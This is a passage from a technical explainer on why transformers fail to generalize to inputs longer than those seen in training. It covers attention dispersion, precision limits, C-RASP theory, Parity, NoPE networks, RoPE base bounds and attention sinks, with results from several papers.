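The right-hand column holds the position values nearly constant. Even 40 fixed numberings, one per length, would contain nearly every distance up to 500, which is about the longest the test requires. If only the networks with new numberings succeed, exposure to the values can't be why randomized training works. Testing the other networks on short inputs with new numberings would show whether the rule they learned depends on specific positions.

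The groups in the bottom row all train on a wide variety of numberings, but their ranges differ. The networks limited to 80 indices would have to learn a rule that works for many numberings, and their longest training inputs would have the same mean gap as the test, about 2. If they fail where the networks with the wider range succeed, neither input length nor spacing explains the failure, which leaves the unfamiliar values. If only the bottom right group succeeds, the network needs both familiar values and a general rule.

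A failure in the top right would be weaker evidence about ordinary training, because irregular numberings make a simple rule such as "look half the length back" unusable, and an ordinary network might have learned that rule. Repeating the experiment with evenly spaced indices could test this. One group would keep a fixed spacing for each length, while the other would draw a new spacing at every step.

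## Failures that remain when every position is familiar

Randomized positions do not remove the other difficulties of long inputs. A 500-token input has far more tokens competing for attention than a 40-token one, however the tokens are numbered. Small errors in the weights can also matter more on long inputs, and some rules are hard for a transformer to learn from strings of any length. Several experiments show such effects even when longer inputs contain no new position values.

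### Attention dispersion

Suppose that one relevant token scores s points higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens. The softmax then gives it the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-s}}.$$

If one token's attention score exceeds every other token's by 5, that token receives 79% of the attention weight in a 40-token input but only 23% in a 500-token one. Keeping the weight at 79% in the longer input would require a score difference of about 7.5, and training on 40-token inputs puts little pressure on the network to learn one that large.

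The weight is still 75% at 50 tokens, which fits poorly with the abrupt failure of He and Wu's reversal networks. Ruoss and colleagues' success on Missing Duplicate also shows that training on short strings can produce score differences large enough for strings of 500 symbols.

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) studied dispersion with a very easy task, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s starts with a 1. Their position encoding only marks whether a symbol comes first, so longer strings contain no new position values. They trained small transformers on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000. The transformers trained on 10-symbol strings did hardly better than guessing. The shorter the training strings, the less attention the first symbol got in the test.

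A one-layer network illustrates the cause. Its output is a weighted sum over all symbols, with $e^c$ times as much weight on the first as on any other. In a string of n symbols, the first is guaranteed to determine the answer only if c is greater than ln(n − 1). With c = 4, that holds for up to 55 symbols. On longer strings, a large enough majority of 0s can outweigh a leading 1.

To fix this, they multiply all attention scores by ln n, which turns $e^{-s}$ in the formula for w into $n^{-s}$. A score difference of 1 then gives the relevant token about half the attention at any length. If the difference is larger, the token's share grows with length. For example, a network that gives it 79% at 40 tokens would give it 90% at 500. With this change, networks trained on any of the four lengths were perfect on 1,000 symbols.

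The benefit was smaller in translation from English to Vietnamese. For models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens, the change raised the BLEU score on longer sentences from 11.4 to 12.4. Training and testing on all lengths gave about 32.5 with or without the change, although that training set was also three times as large. Dispersion probably explains only a small part of the gap.

Language models have since adopted the same remedy. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, note that Qwen uses the ln n factor. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, propose a logarithmic factor only for the part of the attention score that depends on position. In their model, that part affects only nearby tokens. Without this factor, if the weights have a fixed maximum size, a few nearby tokens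 would lose all influence as the input grows, so a head couldn't keep attending to the previous token.

### Errors too small to notice on short strings

A network can also fail on long inputs because its weights are slightly off. Zhu and Chiang trained one-layer transformers, all with the ln n factor, on strings of up to 51 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 511. One task was to decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. The network for this task had no position encoding and no causal mask, so its output depended only on how many 1s and 0s there were. Its accuracy at ten times the training length still averaged only 82.6% over 20 runs.

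The reason is probably that long strings require more precision. Among strings of 51 symbols, the closest cases have 25 or 26 ones, which is 49.0% or 51.0%. A network that sets its threshold at 50.9% instead of 50% makes no mistakes at this length, so training on strings this short can't reveal the error. At 511 symbols, the same threshold gives the wrong answer for about 17% of random strings.

Zhu and Chiang measure how demanding a task is by the share of weight settings within fixed limits that solve it exactly at length n.

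| Task | Position encoding | How the share changes with n | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the first symbol a 1? | index and its square | stays constant | 100.0% |
| Are there more 1s than 0s? | none | shrinks like 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Find the symbol at a given place | index and its square | shrinks like 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| The same, with a modified network | normalized | shrinks like 1/n | 85.1% |
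| Is the number of 1s odd? | none | zero for all but short strings | not trained |

In general, the faster the share shrank, the worse the networks generalized. The one exception was the majority network, where adding a sinusoidal encoding made the share shrink faster but raised accuracy to 87.5%.

New positions do cause trouble when the network has to find the symbol at a given place, because test indices go up to 511. According to the analysis, if the right token is at index k, its score and the next token's score differ by an amount that includes $2\chi k^2$, where χ is a combination of weights that should equal zero. If χ is 0.0001, this term is 0.5 at k = 50 but 50 at k = 500. The modified network keeps the term from growing with length, which raised accuracy from 59.6% to 85.1%. Drawing training indices from a larger range might also help, because a nonzero χ would then cause mistakes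 during training.

### Tasks that standard transformers don't generalize

Length generalization also depends on the task. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained causal transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them up to length 150. For the networks with learned absolute encodings, shifting positions randomly during training covered the later indices, but longer inputs still contained new distances. The networks could copy longer strings only when no symbol repeated. Both copying tasks use the same indices and distances, so unfamiliar position values alone can't explain the difference.

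The last symbol written is enough to find the next one unless symbols repeat, in which case the network also has to keep track of its place.

Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, to explain which tasks generalize to longer sequences. A program can count the earlier tokens that meet a condition, add or subtract counts, and compare them. It can use position only in limited ways, such as checking whether an index is even or whether one token comes immediately before another. For example, a program can check whether a string contains "ab" by counting every b that comes immediately after an a, then checking whether the count is at least one.

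Huang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner generalizes on every task with such a program. For each n, the learner chooses one of the simplest transformers among those that are right on every input up to length n/2. Complexity here includes the number of layers, the size of the weights, and how strongly position alone makes distant tokens attend to each other. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length n. Ordinary training has no explicit penalty on complexity, but Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect.

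The experiments agreed with the theory. Networks with absolute encodings generalized on the 13 of 17 formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule) that have a C-RASP program, and failed on the other four. One of those four looks easy. The network has to check whether the last symbol other than 2 in a string of 0s, 1s and 2s is a 0. However, Huang and colleagues chose the network size and learning rate for each task partly by accuracy on lengths 51 to 100, so only the results on lengths 101 to 150 test generalization beyond the lengths used to make those choices.

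Their proof also shows why copying is difficult. In networks that use position only in the permitted ways, the number of bits that the first half of an input can pass to the second half grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Copying a random binary string of 500 symbols requires passing on 500 bits, while the base-2 logarithm of 500 is about 9. Adding long numbers runs into the same limit.

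This limit may not apply to randomized positions. Reversing a random binary string requires as much information as copying it, yet Ruoss and colleagues' best network got 95.1% of symbols right on lengths 41 to 500. That network was an encoder with a relative position encoding, whereas the theory covers causal networks with absolute position encodings or none. Huang and colleagues leave randomized positions to future work.

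*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses a version of C-RASP with positions to explain persistent errors on FlipFlop, a memory task that resembles the failed language just described. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C\*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP with similar guarantees for an idealized learner, including when the vocabulary grows.

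In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of 16 results on length generalization, more than any of the six other theories. One of its wrong predictions was for a simple lookup, in which the network finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol after it. The version of C-RASP in that comparison can't express this task, but some transformers trained on sequences of up to 32 symbols solved it on sequences with 256.

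### How long the training strings must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't specify how long training strings need to be. Izzo and colleagues give a limit for one-layer transformers whose position encodings repeat with a period Δ. If two such networks differ by at most ε on all inputs up to a certain length, then they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on inputs of any length. A length of the following order is enough:

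$$\max\left\{2^{p/\gamma},\ \frac{C^2\Delta^7|\Sigma|^6\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, and C measures the size of the weights. |Σ| is the number of different tokens, and τ is the largest distance at which relative position can affect attention. With 8 bits of precision, the left-hand term is 256 if γ is 1 and 65,536 if γ is 0.5. In the right-hand term, doubling the vocabulary multiplies the required length by 64, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128. The formula gives a sufficient length, so actual networks may need much less.

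Since the position encodings repeat, inputs longer than Δ contain no new position vectors. For every long input, the proof finds a shorter one in which the tokens that receive attention occur in nearly the same proportions. But the training strings must still be long enough to distinguish different rules. In the majority task, for example, strings of 51 symbols were too short to distinguish a threshold of 50% from 50.9%.

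### Why Parity stays at chance

In the Parity task, a network must decide whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The order of the 1s doesn't affect the answer, yet Ruoss and colleagues' networks stayed near 50% accuracy with every position encoding, ordinary or randomized.

Suitable weights do exist, since Chiang and Cholak built by hand a two-layer encoder that solves Parity at any length. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all n tokens and computes k/n, where k is the number of 1s. Each token compares this value with its own position i/n, which singles out the token at position k. The second layer checks whether that position is even or odd, using a position signal that alternates between 1 and −1. This solution uses positions even though the task doesn't depend on them.

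The difference between the two answers is tiny, though. For even n, the size of the final score is at most 2/n², which is 0.00125 at n = 40 and 0.000008 at n = 500. The score always has the right sign, but it is so small that the network's confidence is barely above 50%. Chiang and Cholak tried to train such networks with many different settings and never succeeded. Slight changes to the weight that computes k/n make accuracy swing up and down, so training can't reach the solution through gradual improvement.

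The underlying problem is that changing any one symbol reverses the answer but changes an average over n symbols by only 1/n. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* cites a 2024 result by Hahn and Rofin that when every symbol can change the answer, small changes in the weights also have large effects, and good solutions are isolated points that training is unlikely to find.

In the paper's own experiment, four-layer RoPE transformers had difficulty even when the inputs were no longer than those in training and every position was familiar. They were trained on 65,536 examples of length 8, although there are only 256 different strings of that length. Their accuracy on a sample of these training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%.

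The networks trained for only 2,048 steps, however, and other networks seem to have learned Parity at the training lengths. Huang and colleagues trained for up to 30,000 steps and apparently found networks with absolute encodings that were perfect on strings of up to 50 symbols. These networks still failed on longer strings. The theory predicts this failure because Parity has no C-RASP program.

### Networks without a position encoding

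NoPE networks receive no position indices, but they also got worse on longer inputs in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments. One possible cause is that an internal position signal, such as 1/t at position t, drifts.

Failures can also occur without a drifting signal from a causal mask. Zhu and Chiang's majority network has no causal mask, yet it makes mistakes on long strings. Such a signal could still cause failures in other networks.

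A drifting signal isn't always harmful. Huang and colleagues also trained causal NoPE networks on sequences of up to 50 symbols, and these generalized to lengths of 101 to 150 on the majority task and on every formal language with a C-RASP program that uses no positions. Between 50 and 150 symbols, 1/t falls to a third of its value. But if a network compares the share of 1s with the share of 0s, both shares contain the same factor 1/t, so the larger one stays larger.

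*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compared NoPE with several other encodings. The researchers trained networks of three sizes on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256, with nine encodings (counting NoPE with and without a special start token) and five random seeds. The best encoding depended on the task:

- For finding the symbol at a given address, sinusoidal encodings generalized. The addresses came from the first 20 places even in long inputs, but the other tokens still had new positions.
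- For the simple lookup of a previous occurrence, relative encodings generalized. Five of the 27 combinations of size and encoding succeeded with at least one seed.
- For tracking nested brackets of one type, only one combination succeeded, and with only one of five seeds. It was a medium-sized NoPE network with a start token.

None of the nine encodings generalized to size 256 when the brackets could be nested at most four deep. RoPE networks trained directly on size 256 had solved this task, so transformers can solve it at that size. One of the failed encodings treats all distances beyond 16 alike, and the networks without any encoding received no position indices. Unfamiliar indices or distances therefore can't explain every failure. However, the test was strict, since an answer counted as correct only if all 513 predictions in a sequence were right.

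### Familiar rotations without retrieval

Language models with RoPE can also fail when all their rotation angles are familiar. In *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier suggestion to reduce RoPE's base from 10,000 to 500. In Llama 2, this shortens the slowest pair's period from about 54,400 tokens to 2,850. Every pair then completes a full turn within the original training length of 4,096 tokens, so longer inputs produce no new angles in any single pair.

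After fine-tuning with this base on 32,000 tokens, the model had low perplexity even at 128,000 tokens, but it couldn't retrieve information from inputs as short as 1,000 tokens. Changing the base may itself have damaged the pretrained model. Men and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by training a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch with a base of 100 on inputs of 4,096 tokens. It could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens, although training had included every distance within those inputs.

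They explain this by comparing a key similar to the query with a random key. If the components of the vectors are independent and identically distributed, the average advantage of the similar key at distance m is proportional to

$$B(m)=\sum_r\cos(m\theta_r).$$

At distance 0, every cosine is 1. As the distance grows, the cosines of the fast pairs vary between −1 and 1 and largely cancel out, so the advantage depends on the slow pairs. With a small base, even the slow pairs turn too quickly, and B(m) can become negative. Random keys then score higher on average than similar ones.

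To keep B(m) positive, the base must be at least 27,000 for a context of 4,000 tokens, 640,000 for 32,000 tokens and 7.8 million for 128,000 tokens. When Men and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 32,000-token sequences with different bases, retrieval was much worse with bases below the calculated minimum, but perplexity hardly changed. The minimum isn't exact. Llama 2 originally used a base of 10,000 for 4,096 tokens, which is below the calculated minimum, and Men and colleagues note that several layers together can reach farther than one.

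### Attention sinks

The assumption of independent components doesn't describe trained models well. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3, Gemma and Olmo models and found that the keys in a head form one tight cluster and the queries another. The clusters point in roughly opposite directions, so most scores are negative. The first token's key is close to zero, so its scores are also close to zero and therefore higher than the negative ones. When a head has nothing to retrieve, most of its attention goes to this token, known as an attention sink. This keeps the head from mixing in irrelevant information.

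RoPE rotates the keys and queries by different amounts, which gradually spreads out the clusters. The clusters stay separate within the training length but begin to overlap beyond it, and ordinary tokens can then score higher than the sink. Without the rotations, the clusters mostly keep their shape on long inputs. Wertheimer and colleagues agree that unfamiliar rotations cause the failure, but they trace the harm to the loss of the sink.

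Attention dispersion affects the sink too, and the formula for w shows how the two problems combine. Suppose, for illustration, that the sink scores 10 points higher than every other token. It gets 73% of the attention at 8,192 tokens but only 25% at 65,536. If the rotations also reduce its lead to 8 points, its share at 65,536 tokens falls to 4%. A moderate change in scores can therefore have a large effect on long inputs.

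To address this, the researchers rotate only part of each key and query, and use only fast rotations. The fast pairs go through their full range of angles during training, while the unrotated parts keep the clusters separate. In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, this improved performance on long inputs compared with earlier methods that need no fine-tuning on longer sequences.

### Competing demands on RoPE

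Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, describe a conflict that doesn't depend on the training length. An attention head should prefer a relevant token to an irrelevant one at any distance, but also distinguish neighbouring positions. Fast rotations make neighbouring positions easy to tell apart, but over long distances they affect the scores almost like random noise and can make the irrelevant token score higher. Slow rotations keep the preference stable but barely change from one token to the next.

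Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a comparison between two keys can't meet both demands beyond some context length. The result concerns one head in one layer, so it doesn't set a limit for a whole model. In 49 task settings, reasoning tasks suffered mainly from unstable preferences and retrieval tasks from poor separation of neighbouring positions. Changing the strength of the fast rotations, without further training, raised accuracy by up to 20 points in Qwen3-8B and up to 25 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though typical gains may be much smaller.

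Unfamiliar positions still account for a large share of the failures in current models. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats unfamiliar positions and attention dispersion as separate problems and addresses only the first. Like Self-Extend, its method needs no further training and gives each group of distant tokens a single position index, but it always uses the smallest group size that keeps all indices within the trained range.

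On Qwen3-8B, which supports 32,000 tokens, the method raised the average RULER score over six lengths from 73.1 to 86.7. It doesn't change the model's attention at the four lengths up to 32,000, so the gain comes from inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, where scores rose by about 41 points on average. Tang and colleagues caution that even when the rotation angles are familiar, the vectors inside the network may still differ from those in training.
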